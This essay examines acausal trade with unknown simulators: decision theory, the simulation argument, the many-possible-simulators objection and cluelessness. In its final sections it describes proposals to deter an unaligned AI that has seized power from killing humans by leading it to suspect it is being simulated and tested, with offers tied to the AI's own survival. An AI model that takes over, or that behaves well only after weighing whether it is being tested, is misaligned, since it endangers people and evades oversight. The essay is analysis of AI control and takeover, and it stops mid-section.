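# Acausal trade with unknown simulators: whether a bargain is possible without knowing who they are or what they want

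## Trade without contact, and simulators as trading partners

Acausal trade is cooperation between agents with no causal contact. Each does what it predicts the other wants because it predicts that the other will do the same. The agents may live in separate universes, or in regions of space too far apart for light to travel between them. Neither can send the other a message, check what the other did, or punish it for cheating. The idea comes from decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose, and much of the discussion has been on internet forums.

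In one version of acausal trade, an agent who may be living in a computer simulation could try to please the simulator, meaning whoever runs the simulation, in the hope of a reward. Unlike an ordinary trader, this agent does not know who the other party is, what it wants, or whether it exists. The available evidence fits many possible simulators with different values, a problem called underdetermination. Whether a bargain is possible despite this problem depends first on how trade without contact could work.

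### The prisoner's dilemma between copies

In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, two players who cannot communicate each choose once whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets $100 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $150 and the cooperator gets nothing. Defecting pays more whatever the other player does. A player who defects gets $150 instead of $100 if the other cooperates, and $1 instead of nothing if the other defects. If both players reason this way, they get $1 each instead of the $100 each they would have gotten by both cooperating.

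Now suppose the players are two exact copies of one agent, in separate rooms, with the same information. They reason identically, so they make the same choice. The only possible outcomes are that both cooperate and get $100 each, or both defect and get $1 each. Neither copy causes the other to cooperate, but a copy that decides to cooperate learns that the other does too.

The match does not have to be perfect. Let p be the probability that the other player makes the same choice. Cooperating then brings 100p dollars on average and defecting brings p + 150(1 − p), so cooperating is better when p exceeds about 0.60. The players do not have to be copies either. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) describes programs called FairBots, each of which cooperates only if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two FairBots running on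 separate computers have no effect on each other. Still, no opponent can defect against a FairBot that cooperates, because the FairBot has already proved that the opponent will cooperate. The programs need access to each other's code, which a distant partner does not normally supply.

### Newcomb's problem and three decision theories

Philosophers disagree about whether this kind of correlation should count in a decision. The standard test case is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent may take either an opaque box alone or both the opaque box and a transparent one that holds $1,000. A predictor with a nearly perfect record has already put $1 million in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty.

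Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule of choosing the act with the best expected causal effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* states the central requirement that outcomes depend on the act causally, since evidence alone is not enough. In Newcomb's problem, nothing the agent does now can change what is in the boxes, so a follower of CDT takes both and gets $1,000 more than the opaque box alone holds. Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule of choosing the act that would be the best news about the world. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, taking only the opaque box is worth $990,000 on average and taking both is worth $11,000, so a follower of EDT takes only the opaque box.

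Updateless decision theory (UDT) is the rule of following the policy that would have looked best before any observations. Before the prediction, the best policy is to take one box. A follower of UDT does so even if both boxes are transparent and the million is visible. A follower of EDT who could see the million would take both boxes, because the choice would no longer be evidence about whether the money is there.

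In the dilemma between copies, followers of EDT and UDT cooperate and followers of CDT defect. Professional philosophers have not settled which approach is right. In a 2020 survey, 39% favoured taking both of Newcomb's boxes and 31% favoured taking one. Acausal trade would have a weak foundation if it depended entirely on the less popular view.

A follower of CDT can have reason to take one box if the predictor works by simulating the agent and watching what it does. The agent then cannot tell whether it is the original or the simulated copy. If it is the copy, taking one box causes the predictor to put $1 million in front of the original. An agent who thinks each possibility equally likely, and who cares what the original receives, will compare a one-half chance of causing a gain of $1 million with a one-half chance of losing $1,000, and will take one box. In the forum discussion *If we're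 in a sim, it's being used for acausal trade*, one participant doubts that any existing decision theory is free enough of flaws for anyone to be sure that acausal trade happens. Another answers that, as far as they understand it, even CDT permits trade based on simulations. It would take a much longer discussion to work out how far each theory supports the bargain, for the simulator as well as for the agent.

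### A partner whose values the agent knows

The mechanism is easiest to follow when each side knows what the other wants. Suppose that several factions on Earth cannot agree on what to do with the rest of the universe, so they divide it rather than fight. Each sends out probes to pursue its own values in its share. The probes travel so far apart that, because space is expanding, no new signal can pass between them. Each can still see old light from the others' regions, so it knows roughly what is there. On arrival, each probe turns part of its stars' matter into computers, at first only to work out how to serve its own faction better. Later it uses them to simulate the agents on the other probes.

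Suppose probe A has landed where it can produce either 10 units of what its own faction values or 40 units of what B's faction values, and B's position is the reverse. Each faction gets 10 units if both probes serve their own factions, and 40 if each probe serves the other's. Probe A will therefore work for B's faction if its simulations show a high enough probability that B will work for A's faction on the same terms. If p is again the probability that the two choices match, serving B's faction brings A's faction 40p. Refusing brings 10 + 40(1 − p), where the second term accounts for the chance that B serves A's faction anyway. The trade is worth making once p exceeds 0.625. A probe can also trade only part of its region, serving the other faction around those stars where its own faction loses little by it.

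The setup favours trade because both probes left the same planet and each carries records of what the other's faction wanted. Each also knows that the other exists and that the other knows the same about it. Partners in unrelated universes would have to get all of this knowledge some other way, and limits on computing power may well prevent anyone from simulating such partners.

Everett branches are an intermediate case. On the many-worlds reading of quantum mechanics, every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some parallel history, called an Everett branch. Two branches that separated last year cannot communicate in any ordinary way, but they share everything up to then. An agent in one branch can therefore know a great deal about who lives in the other and what they care about, much as the probes do.

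### The simulation argument

The reason for taking simulators seriously as trading partners is an argument the philosopher Nick Bostrom made in *Are you living in a computer simulation?* (2003). He considered "posthuman" civilisations, which have most of the technology that physical law allows. Such a civilisation could run ancestor-simulations, detailed simulations of the mental history of people like its own forebears. Bostrom assumed that a computer running the right processes would be conscious. He estimated that a computer with the mass of a large planet could run one ancestor-simulation by using less than a millionth of its processing power for one second.

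Let f be the fraction of human-level civilisations that survive to the posthuman stage, g the fraction of those that take an interest in running ancestor-simulations, and N the average number that each interested civilisation runs. The fraction of all people with human-type experiences who live in simulations is then

fgN / (fgN + 1).

Even small values of f and g make this large if N is large. If one civilisation in a hundred survives, one in a hundred of the survivors is interested, and each of those runs a million simulations, then fgN is 100 and the fraction is 100/101, about 99%. So at least one of three things must hold:

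1. Almost no civilisation at the human level reaches the posthuman stage.
2. Almost no posthuman civilisation has any interest in running ancestor-simulations.
3. Almost everyone with experiences like ours lives in a simulation.

Bostrom gets from this fraction to a belief about oneself with what he calls a bland indifference principle. Under this principle, someone who knows that a fraction x of people with human-type experiences live in simulations, and has no information about which group they are in, should assign probability x to living in one.

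Counting breaks down if the universe is infinite, since there may then be infinitely many people inside simulations and infinitely many outside, which leaves the ratio undefined. Bostrom (2025), in *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, proposes using densities instead. His method draws a sphere around a point in the bottom level of reality and takes the limit, as the sphere grows, of the fraction of observations inside it that are of the relevant kind. There are infinitely many even numbers and infinitely many multiples of ten, but by the same method half of all whole numbers are even and a tenth are multiples of ten. A weight given to a world or to a copy of an agent when simple counting fails is called its measure. Everett branches also need a measure, because quantum mechanics gives some branches more weight than others, however many there are. In any of these settings, the probability of living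 in a simulation is the share of measure inside simulations.

Bostrom claims only that one of the three propositions is true, not that we live in a simulation. He also needs no premise about why anyone would run a simulation. In a mailing-list message, *Re: New website* (Bostrom 2001), he listed possible motives, including curiosity, art, nostalgia, the study of alternative histories, and a wish to act out the life of some historical figure. Any of these would serve his argument equally well, but simulators with different motives would be very different trading partners. His restriction to descendants is methodological, because the indifference reasoning is more secure for ancestor-simulations, and he accepts that simulators might create people quite unlike their own ancestors. He sees no clear way to estimate how closely the simulators resemble us, except perhaps by speculating about their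 motives.

Bostrom observed that if nobody can be sure of living in base reality, everybody has to consider that simulators may reward or punish them for what they do, perhaps on moral grounds. Even people in base reality would then have a reason to behave well. But he drew almost no practical advice from this. He thought most of our beliefs should change only slightly, given "our lack of confidence in our ability to understand the ways of posthumans".

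### What a trade with simulators must specify

The forum essay *Who's afraid of acausal trades* observes that the parties to an ordinary trade make contact twice, first to learn each other's demands and later to check that each has delivered. In an acausal trade they never make contact, so they have to work out by reasoning what they would otherwise have learned. For a trade with simulators, they have to work out five things.

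1. Who the partner is. If the agent cannot single out one simulator, it needs some way to weight the candidates. The probes could consult their records; an agent inside a simulation has only its general picture of what civilisations might exist and what they might do.
2. Which act the partner wants. The agent must also be able to perform it, and it is possible that we have nothing simulators would care to buy.
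3. What the partner gives in return. It has to be something the agent values and the simulator can deliver, such as a continued existence outside the simulation or a share of resources in the simulator's own world.
4. Why the return depends on the act. If the simulator will pay whatever the agent does, the agent has no reason to do anything.
5. The price. The essay treats every trade as a bet: the less confident a party is of getting the return, the less it should offer.

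Commenters questioned the essay closely on the fourth requirement, with good reason. The essay's example is a long-vanished civilisation that cared about apples, whose descendants, if any exist, would give fifty dollars to charity for an apple left in the right spot. One commenter pointed out that this is an easier case than it looks. If the descendants come and check, the apple causes the donation, and only the initial contact is missing. If they never check and only predict, their prediction has to depend somehow on what the agent does. Otherwise, the agent could keep the apple and the charity would still get the money.

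A simulator is better placed than those descendants because it runs the agent's whole mind on its own computer, so it can watch the choice and reward it accordingly. Inside the simulation, the act causes the reward in the ordinary way. Making the partner's response depend on the agent's choice, the hardest part of other acausal trades, is therefore fairly easy here. The hard part is that the agent can't observe the simulator and, unlike the probes, can't look up who its partner is or what it wants.

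### The condition with one simulator

The arithmetic is simple if the agent knows there is only one kind of simulator, knows what that simulator wants, and trusts it to keep its side of the bargain. Suppose the agent controls a solar system and wants all the matter in it for its own projects, while the simulator wants one planet left alone. The agent cannot tell whether it is in base reality or in a simulation, so its decision applies to both cases.

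Let q be the probability that it is in a simulation. If it is, leaving the planet alone earns a reward R, which the simulator pays in its own world, where the agent's projects can go ahead. If the agent is in base reality, leaving the planet alone costs it c and nobody pays. The expected gain from compliance is qR − (1 − q)c, so compliance pays when

qR > (1 − q)c.

The simulated planet is worth nothing to the simulator. The simulator rewards the simulated agent for sparing that planet because it hopes that an agent following the same reasoning, in some base reality beyond the simulator's reach, will spare a real one. That hope is the acausal part of the bargain, and it is also why a simulator might not give the reward once the simulation has run.

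The condition assumes that the agent loses nothing it values by giving up resources inside a simulation. This is reasonable for an agent who wants real matter put to a certain use, because a simulated planet is an entry in a computer's memory, and sparing it takes nothing away from the agent's projects. The assumption fails for an agent who cares about its own experiences, or about the people around it if people in simulations are conscious. Someone who gives up a comfort inside a simulation still goes without it. If the agent loses c by complying, whether or not it is in a simulation, the condition becomes qR > c, and the minimum reward rises by c.

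| Probability q of living in a simulation | R must exceed, if spending in a simulation costs nothing | R must exceed, if it costs as much as real spending |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99c | 100c |
| 20% | 4c | 5c |
| 33% | 2c | 3c |
| 50% | 1c | 2c |
| 90% | 0.11c | 1.11c |

The assumption hardly matters when q is low, but when q is 90% it cuts the required reward to a tenth, so a simulator can get a real planet for much less than the planet is worth to the agent.

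No one knows what value q should take. In his 2003 paper, Bostrom suggested dividing one's belief about evenly among the three propositions, which would make the probability roughly a third. Harris, in *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered*, reports that Bostrom put it at around 20% in 2005. By 2025 Bostrom spoke only of a "substantial probability" and preferred not to give a number, partly because it would suggest more precision than he had.

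These figures aren't quite what the agent needs, because they cover simulations run for any purpose, and a simulator who is merely curious offers no reward. If the agent is in a simulation with probability 20%, but only one simulation in ten belongs to a simulator who offers a reward for the planet, the left side of the condition shrinks to 0.02R while the right side stays at 0.8c, so the reward has to exceed 40c. A rich simulator could still provide that. A second simulator who rewards the opposite act is a worse problem, because its reward is subtracted from the sum and the agent has, so far, no way to tell how large it is.

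## The objection that too many kinds of simulator are possible

An agent that wants to please its simulator has to know what would please it. David Matolcsi raised this problem in a 2025 comment on *Karma Tests in Logical Counterfactual Simulations*, a forum post about simulators who hide the outside world so thoroughly that they alter even the mathematics and logic of the simulated agents. The post suggests that a powerful AI might treat weaker agents well if it could not rule out being tested in this way. Matolcsi asked how the AI could know that its simulators are human, and so that it should be kind to humans. They might instead care about octopuses, or be crystal people who want only that nobody in other universes breaks rocks.

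Advising the AI to be kind to all "agents" does not solve the problem. The AI would still have to work out what counts as an agent and why its simulators would want it to keep existing agents alive when it could create new ones. An AI that doubts its own logic has little basis for answering these questions.

Matolcsi raised this objection although he had proposed a trade of the same general kind himself, in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024), with humanity's descendants as the simulators. He accepts that the objection applies to some extent to every proposal for trading with simulators. The essay replied to Nate Soares, an AI researcher who granted that some copies of us are in simulations but saw "no particular reason" to expect those simulations to reward an AI for sparing humans. Matolcsi's version of the objection is stronger. One good reason to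 expect the reward would answer Soares, but Matolcsi adds rival simulators who want other things, so that reason would also have to outweigh the reasons to expect a reward for something else.

### Dilution, cancellation and conflict

If many kinds of simulator are possible, a trade could fail in three ways. Each simulator may be too unlikely for its reward to matter (dilution), some may punish what others reward (cancellation), or their demands may be impossible to meet together (conflict). People who raise the objection often have all three problems in mind at once, but a larger reward overcomes only some of them.

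Let s be the share of simulators who reward an act with R, and t the share who penalise it by the same amount. The rest don't care. As before, q is the probability that the agent is in a simulation, and c is what the act costs in base reality. The act pays when

q(s − t)R > (1 − q)c.

If, for example, q is 1/2, R is 10 and c is 1, the expected gain from the act is 5(s − t) − 0.5, which is positive only if s exceeds t by more than 0.1.

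Dilution is the case where t is zero and s is small. If there are n equally likely kinds of simulator, and what each wants is unrelated to what the others want, then s is 1/n for any one act. With five kinds, the agent expects to gain 0.5 by pleasing one of them. With ten it expects to gain nothing, and with twenty it expects to lose 0.25, so the trade fails once n reaches 10.

Trying to please all ten simulators does not help. An agent in a simulation has only one simulator, so it gets only one reward of 10. An agent in base reality performs all ten acts at a loss and gets no reward. If the agent is equally likely to be in either situation, its expected gain exactly equals its expected loss.

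The limit of ten depends heavily on the figures. If the reward is 1,000, or if the agent loses only 0.01 by acting, the trade is worthwhile for any number of kinds below 1,000. Trade can therefore be worthwhile despite many possible kinds of simulator if the simulators are rich and ask for little. The result also depends on whether the agent considers each kind separately or groups together those that reward the same act. Suppose there are a thousand equally likely kinds of simulator, and 150 of them would reward the sparing of humans, each for its own reasons. Then s is 0.15 and the trade is worthwhile, even though each kind has a probability of only 0.1%.

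Cancellation behaves differently, as the table shows for two sizes of reward.

| Share who reward the act (s) | Share who penalise it (t) | Expected gain if R = 10 | Expected gain if R = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0% | 1.00 | 149.5 |
| 30% | 15% | 0.25 | 74.5 |
| 30% | 25% | −0.25 | 24.5 |
| 30% | 30% | −0.50 | −0.5 |
| 25% | 30% | −0.75 | −25.5 |

When the two shares are exactly equal, no reward is large enough to make the act worthwhile. But when the reward is large, even a small difference between the shares matters. With R at 1,000, the trade goes through if s exceeds t by more than a tenth of a percentage point. So someone who thinks that cancellation blocks a trade with rich simulators has to claim that the two sides match almost exactly, or that the opponents are ahead. If the opponents are ahead, the agent has a strong reason to refuse, rather than no reason either way.

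In a conflict, the agent can't do everything that the simulators want, but nobody punishes it. One kind of simulator may want a planet's rock left unbroken, and another may want the same rock turned into housing for new minds. If the first kind has a share of 40% and the second 30%, the agent expects to gain 1.5 by serving the first and 1.0 by serving the second, so it serves the first and loses only the smaller trade.

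Conflict is a bigger problem for the idea of satisfying everybody. The Karma Tests post's author replied to Matolcsi that an AI could be kind to all weaker agents, including humans, octopuses and insects, because the reachable universe holds about 10²² stars. Matolcsi agreed that there is room for humans and mosquitoes, but he thought the room would run out if the AI also had to consider looser notions of "agent" and "existing". Under such notions, there is no limit to the beings an AI could be asked to create.

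### The many-gods objection to Pascal's wager

Philosophers have raised a similar objection to Pascal's wager since the eighteenth century. Blaise Pascal held that believing in God is the best bet even if God probably does not exist, because the reward for belief would be infinite and the stake is finite. Denis Diderot replied in 1746 that an imam could reason just as well this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* describes how later writers added more possible gods. J. L. Mackie pointed out that the church which offers salvation might be that of the Anabaptists, the Mormons, or the worshippers of Kali or Odin. James Cargile showed how easily one can invent candidates. For every real number x, he suggested, there could be a God who likes contemplating x more than any other activity.

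The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager about God* describes the simplest form of cancellation. Worshipping Yahweh brings infinite reward if Yahweh exists and infinite punishment if Allah exists, and worshipping Allah does the reverse. Some defenders of the wager reply that it at least favours believing in some god over believing in none. Critics respond by imagining a "Professor's God" who rewards humble sceptics and punishes people who adopt a religion out of self-interest.

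The same objection applies to the advice to be generally good in case a simulator is watching. A simulator might reward only agents who ignore the possibility of simulators. If it were looking for agents who are kind without expecting a reward, it would have a practical reason to turn away those who were kind for the reward.

The two problems have the same structure, but the analogy fails in two places. The first is the size of the reward, which is infinite in Pascal's wager. Any positive probability multiplied by infinity is still infinity, so a god with one chance in a billion offers the same expected reward as a god with one chance in two, and spreading the probability over many gods does not lower it. Defenders of the wager have therefore had to add a rule to make probability matter. George Schlesinger proposes that when several expectations are infinite, one should bet on the most probable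 outcome. Others first discard the improbable gods and then compare payoffs among the rest, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that it seems irrational to discard any possibility when the stakes are high enough.

An agent can consider every possible simulator without a special rule by multiplying each one's probability by the reward it offers. A simulator half as likely as another has to offer twice as much to have the same influence on the agent. Simulators have finite resources, so their rewards are finite. A very improbable simulator could still outweigh the others by offering an enormous reward, but it would need the resources to provide it.

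The other difference is that simulators are physical agents. They have motives, they pay for their computers, and they could use their computing power on something other than simulations. Evidence can bear on all of this. For instance, *If we're in a sim, it's being used for acausal trade* argues that even a simulation of Earth made for entertainment would contain valuable information about who ends up with power and what they want. The simulation's makers would sell that information to anyone interested in acausal trades, and the buyers would then run fewer simulations of their own. Such a market may not exist, but the argument is about costs and incentives, and nobody could argue this way about Cargile's gods. Similarly, Matolcsi answered Soares that an AI could ask who would be interested in simulating this particular moment in history.

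Jeff Jordan, defending Pascal's wager, proposed dismissing outlandish gods because no tradition supports them, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy says this is hard to distinguish from prejudice. Reasoning about simulators' motives and costs is better, but it helps more in working out who runs simulations than what they reward. A company that simulates Earth for entertainment, for example, may not care what any agent does to the rocks. All the evidence also comes from inside what may be a simulation, which limits how far an agent can trust it.

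### From "we cannot tell" to "they cancel out"

Someone who accepts all this might still object that the agent knows too little about simulators to favour any act, so the possible simulators cancel out. But ignorance alone doesn't imply that the probabilities balance exactly, so the objection needs a further principle. Eva's *Principles of Indifference* gives the usual one, which says that a rational agent with no relevant evidence divides its confidence equally among the possible outcomes. The paper adds that this principle leads to paradox and that many philosophers reject it for that reason.

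The paradox arises because one can divide up the possibilities in more than one way. Greaves (2016), in *Cluelessness*, gives the example of a book about to be drawn from a shelf, where all one knows is that each book has a single-colour cover. The probability of red is 1/2 if the possibilities are "red" and "not red", but 1/n if they are a list of n colours.

An agent reasoning about simulators has the same problem. If it asks only whether its simulator rewards sparing humans, it gives "yes" a probability of 1/2, and with the illustrative figures its expected gain from sparing them is 2. If it lists twenty things a simulator might care about, including humans, it gives humans a probability of 1/20 and expects to lose 0.25 by sparing them. If it asks whether the simulator rewards or punishes sparing humans, it gives each a probability of 1/2, the expected reward and punishment cancel, and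 it expects to lose 0.5. The agent is equally ignorant in all three cases, but cancellation occurs only in the third because the way the question is framed guarantees it.

One can reject this kind of reasoning and still accept the simulation argument. Bostrom's bland indifference principle starts from a known fraction of people who live in simulations. The agent can use that fraction to assign probabilities, but it has no such fraction for simulators who prefer octopuses.

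Greaves thinks we should keep indifference in some cases. Someone who knows only that a coin is about to be flipped should surely give heads a probability of 1/2. Doctors' advice often relies on indifference too, because the analysis of a medical trial usually starts from a "flat" prior, which favours no hypothesis over another. She defends restricted forms of the principle for cases where every story about what an act might cause has an exact counterpart about not acting. Helping an old lady across the road might, through a long chain of accidents, lead to an additional murderous dictator in the next century. But not helping her might do so in the same way, and we have no more reason to believe one story than the other. The two possibilities therefore cancel out when we compare the expected value of helping with that of not helping. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness.

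The expected effect is zero here, but the actual effects do not cancel. Greaves makes the point with a random walk, in which each step goes up or down with equal probability. The total's typical distance from zero grows with the square root of the number of steps. Suppose that 10,000 equally common kinds of simulator care about some act, and that a coin toss settled which way each of them leans. One side would typically outnumber the other by about 80 kinds, or 0.8% of the total. With a reward of 1,000, that is eight times the difference needed to decide the matter. There would almost certainly be a right answer about whether to perform the act, but the agent would have no idea what it was. It would therefore expect zero gain from simulators and would refuse, because the act costs something.

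An agent can reasonably treat some of the possible simulators in Matolcsi's objection as cancelling out. For any crystal people who want rocks left whole, one can imagine others, equally well supported, who want them smashed, so the agent can leave the rocks out of its decision.

### Cluelessness about what simulators want

Humans are a harder case than rocks because the reasons for and against sparing them are not symmetrical. Simulators descended from people like us might want humans protected out of sympathy, while those descended from AIs that displaced their makers might want to use the humans' planet for their own purposes. The first reason depends on sympathy and the second on how a struggle between AIs and their makers is likely to end, so an agent has no common basis for treating the two as cancelling exactly.

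Greaves calls this complex cluelessness. It arises when there are some reasons to think that one act would have systematically better consequences, some reasons to think that the alternative would, and no clear way to weigh them. Her main example is a charity that distributes bednets against malaria. The nets save children's lives, which affects the size of the population. There are serious arguments that this is good for other people and serious arguments that it is bad, and the effect may be larger than the direct benefit. *Cluelessness* concludes that no plausible principle requires equal confidence in two claims just because the arguments about them are inconclusive. The Stanford Encyclopedia raises a similar doubt about Pascal's move from "reason can decide nothing here" to even odds on God's existence.

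Greaves explores the alternative of giving the agent imprecise probabilities. The agent then holds a set of probability functions rather than just one, with a function for each way of weighing the evidence that the evidence does not rule out. Suppose that on some of these weightings the opponents of sparing humans outnumber the supporters by 20 percentage points, and on others the supporters lead by 30. With q at 1/2, R at 10 and c at 1, the expected gain from sparing humans then runs from −1.5 to +1.0, so the agent can't say whether it is positive or negative.

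This differs from an expected gain of zero. An agent sure that the gain was exactly zero should spare humans if it found any unrelated advantage in doing so, even one worth only 0.1. An agent with the range above would be no nearer a decision, because the same advantage would only shift its range to between −1.4 and +1.1.

A larger reward does not help either. With R at 1,000, the range runs from −100.5 to +149.5, so the agent has more at stake but is just as unsure of the sign. A rich simulator can overcome dilution by offering more, but not cluelessness, because simulators who want the opposite may be able to offer as much.

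What the agent should do then depends on the rule it follows. Greaves compares three.

- On a liberal rule, an act is permissible unless some alternative is better on every weighting. Both sparing humans and not sparing them are then permissible.
- On a restrictive rule, an act is permissible only if no alternative is better on any weighting. Neither act is then permissible, and the agent faces a dilemma.
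- On a "supervaluational" rule, it is indeterminate whether either act is permissible.

She finds the last the most promising account of why such choices feel so uncomfortable, though she calls this part of her paper tentative. None of the three requires the agent to comply. This is a problem for a simulator that rewards agents in the hope of compliance in base reality, because if the agents' reasoning leaves them free to comply or not, the simulator can't count on getting anything in return.

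There are good reasons not to overstate cluelessness. On the orthodox view, a rational agent somehow settles on one probability for each claim and acts on those probabilities. Greaves allows that this may be correct. She also observes that people choosing a job or deciding whether to have children face inconclusive arguments of different kinds on each side, and most of them decide without paralysis. But they can draw on the experience of others who have taken similar jobs or had children, whereas no agent has a record of how earlier agents fared with their simulators.

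The range can also be too wide. Some philosophers hold that an agent with no relevant evidence should spread its confidence over everything from 0 to 1. Rinard argues in *Against Radical Credal Imprecision* that this conflicts with plausible judgements about which of two claims deserves more confidence, and that in certain cases it makes learning impossible. Suppose an agent starts with the full range for the claim that its simulator wants humans spared, then finds evidence that is a hundred times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. A starting probability of one in a million rises only to about one in ten thousand. However strong the evidence, some starting probabilities in the range are so low that they stay close to zero, so the range hardly narrows. To learn anything about simulators, an agent has to start with a narrower range.

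An agent considering such a bargain also has to allow for kinds of simulator it has never thought of. The title of the forum discussion *I can't conveniently assume good and bad unknown unknowns 'cancel out'* rejects the assumption that such unknowns balance out. One participant hopes that experiments could eventually help us understand judgement in these conditions, perhaps by having AI systems predict outcomes in a complex simulated world where the experimenters can check the answers, though nobody can check answers about simulators in this way.

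A trade would still be possible if every reasonable weighting favored the same choice. With the figures used here, the supporters of an act would have to lead its opponents by more than 10 percentage points under every such weighting. If their lead ranged from 15 to 30 points, the expected gain would range from 0.25 to 1.0, and the agent should comply even without knowing which simulator it had.

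## The view that the simulators are probably successful civilisations like ours

An agent could get past this objection if one kind of simulator were much more likely than the others and wanted something definite. Since 2007, several writers have claimed that this is the case for an AI that has just taken power from the people who built it. If the AI is "unaligned", meaning that its goals differ from theirs, it may be about to kill them, perhaps only because it wants their planet. On this view, the AI should suspect that it is in a simulation run by a civilisation that is much like its builders' but succeeded in building an AI that shares its values. The AI could work out that such simulators would want the humans left alive.

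### From deterrence to anthropic capture

Matolcsi, in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, traces the idea to a message that Rolf Nelson sent in 2007 to SL4, an internet mailing list. Nelson asked readers to suppose that one of two things will happen in 2040, and that nobody can change the odds. Either people build a friendly AI and all is well, or they accidentally release a rogue AI whose only goal is to work out some calculation to 400 decimal places. The rogue AI would turn the whole Earth into computers to do this, killing everyone as a side effect.

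Nelson thought that people in 2007 could still make a loud public promise about what they would do if a friendly AI arrived. They would ask it to create a copy of the rogue AI that might have existed instead, with the same goals, beliefs and observations, and to run the copy until it was about to destroy mankind. They would switch the copy off before it finished its calculation if it went ahead, but let it finish if it turned friendly and found a harmless way to do the calculation. A real rogue AI would have read about the promise on the internet, and it might hold back because it couldn't tell whether it was the original or the copy.

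The philosopher Adam Elga had described a similar predicament in 2004. In his example, a human villain called Dr. Evil cannot tell whether he is the original or a duplicate whose makers will torture it unless it surrenders. Elga concluded that Dr. Evil should surrender, but Nelson noted on his blog that Elga was not entirely comfortable with this conclusion.

Nelson's rogue AI is unusually easy to reward. It wants a finite calculation completed, and a simulated AI can complete it just as well, so the simulators can reward it by leaving a computer running. An AI that wants as many real paperclips as possible would be harder to reward, because simulated paperclips are worth nothing to it.

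The problem of rival simulators came up almost at once. Michael Vassar commented on Nelson's *Things that could go wrong* (2007), a list of ways the plan might fail, that the AI might find itself more likely to be in some other type of simulation, where friendliness is not the best policy. It might even serve an unlikely type of simulator if that type offered an infinite reward. Nelson's revised list, *Things that could go wrong (version 2)* (2012), includes the possibility that other simulation arguments completely overwhelm his own in the AI's calculations. The AI's behaviour would then be hard to predict or influence.

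In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom briefly discussed the idea under the name "anthropic capture". An AI is subject to anthropic capture if it thinks it might be in a simulation and therefore tries to act in ways that its simulators will reward. Bostrom treated this as a way to control a dangerous AI. The method depends on what the AI believes, so it could restrain even an AI that nobody is simulating.

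### The ten-planet offer

Matolcsi's September 2024 essay sets out the terms in much more detail. It also offers property in the simulators' own world as the reward, instead of Nelson's permission to finish a task. The scheme has four steps.

1. A civilisation builds an AI that shares its values and goes on to control a large part of the universe.
2. It spends a small fraction of its resources on simulating worlds that are on the verge of building powerful AI. The simulations only have to fool a "young" AI, one that is clever enough to take over a planet but has not had time to build far more intelligent successors. If computer simulations aren't convincing enough, the civilisation can use real planets surrounded by fake stars.
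3. When an unaligned AI takes over one of these worlds, the simulators watch what it does. They want it to stop anyone building other dangerous AIs, leave the humans unharmed, and rewrite its own code so that it will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years.
4. If the AI does all this, the simulators reveal themselves and give it ten real planets. If it does not, they stop it, and the best it can expect is a computer to run on.

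The AI has to rewrite its code before it makes itself much more intelligent or tries to find out whether it is in a simulation. After that it may conquer the rest of its universe. As its territory grows, it will become more certain that nobody would bother to simulate anything so large, but by then its rewritten code will stop it from harming the humans.

Matolcsi's scheme needs only a larger simulation run by far more advanced beings, not one that we build with present technology to keep an AI in. In *What if we make it think it's in a simulation?*, an online supplement to their book, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a smart AI would easily see through a simulation we built, but they allow that it might worry a little about the larger kind.

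The condition for a single simulator was qR > (1 − q)c. Here the reward R is ten planets and the cost c is one, so compliance pays when

10q > 1 − q,

which means that q, the probability of being in a simulation, must exceed 1/11, or about 9%. An AI that puts q at 50% expects to gain 4.5 planets by sparing the humans.

The calculation assumes that the AI values ten planets ten times as much as one, that it cares only about planets in base reality, and that its simulators will hand over the planets they promise. If it thinks there is only a 50% chance that they will, as one commenter on the essay suggests it would, the offer is worth five planets to it and the threshold rises to 1/6. Other commenters doubt that people could bind their future selves to such a promise. The AI could also lose more than one planet if sparing the Earth delayed its expansion into space.

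Whether q can reach 1/11 depends on how often civilisations succeed and how many simulations they run. Suppose that one civilisation in a hundred succeeds and an unaligned AI takes over the other 99. If each successful civilisation simulates ten takeovers, there are ten simulated AIs for every 99 real ones. A young AI should then put q at 10/109, or about 9.2%, just above 1/11. With a thousand simulations for each success, q is about 91%. For ten simulations, the successful civilisation would give up 100 planets in rewards, a tiny share of its resources if it controls anything like the 10²² stars within reach. Matolcsi therefore thinks that more simulations can make up for a low chance of success, unless the chance is astronomically low, as Soares suspects it may be. This simple counting may be invalid in an infinite universe. In that case, Matolcsi would fall back on the real planets with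 fake stars, since he finds it hard to see why they should have less measure than the Earth.

The AI also has to know what the simulators would reward. Matolcsi says that he would reduce the ten planets in proportion to the number of people killed during the takeover, but would still give two if some humans were left permanently alive and free. He would also give two to an AI that killed everyone but kept them going as conscious copies on a computer. He would add up to ten planets for improvements to the Earth that he approved of and its inhabitants did not really object to. An AI that guesses the simulators' wishes only roughly can therefore still earn something. Matolcsi thinks it would guess well, because its training will have made it good at predicting what humans approve of. It doesn't have to work out what would be ideal for humans, since the main request is to leave them alone.

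An AI that wants only to survive, or to finish a limited task like Nelson's calculation, might accept a much bigger deal. The simulators would ask it to build a successor that shares human values, with a safeguard to protect the original, and then hand over power. Under Matolcsi's proposal, they would guarantee the survival of an AI that did this, give a 50% chance to one that merely spared the humans, and give at most 25% to one that harmed them unnecessarily. Suppose that in base reality the AI is certain to survive if it keeps power but has a 90% chance if it hands power over. Compared with merely sparing the humans, handing over power raises its chance of survival by 50 percentage points in a simulation and lowers it by 10 in base reality. It should therefore hand over power if q, its probability of being in a simulation, exceeds 1/6.

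### Who would simulate this moment?

All of this depends on whether the AI can infer who its simulators are. Matolcsi starts from the AI's situation, in which control of a planet is passing from a species to something the species has built. Whoever ends up in control after such a transition has an evident interest in it, because it is the turning point of their own history. So one salient hypothesis is that the simulators come from a world like the simulated one, and are either a civilisation that kept control of its AI or an unaligned AI that took control.

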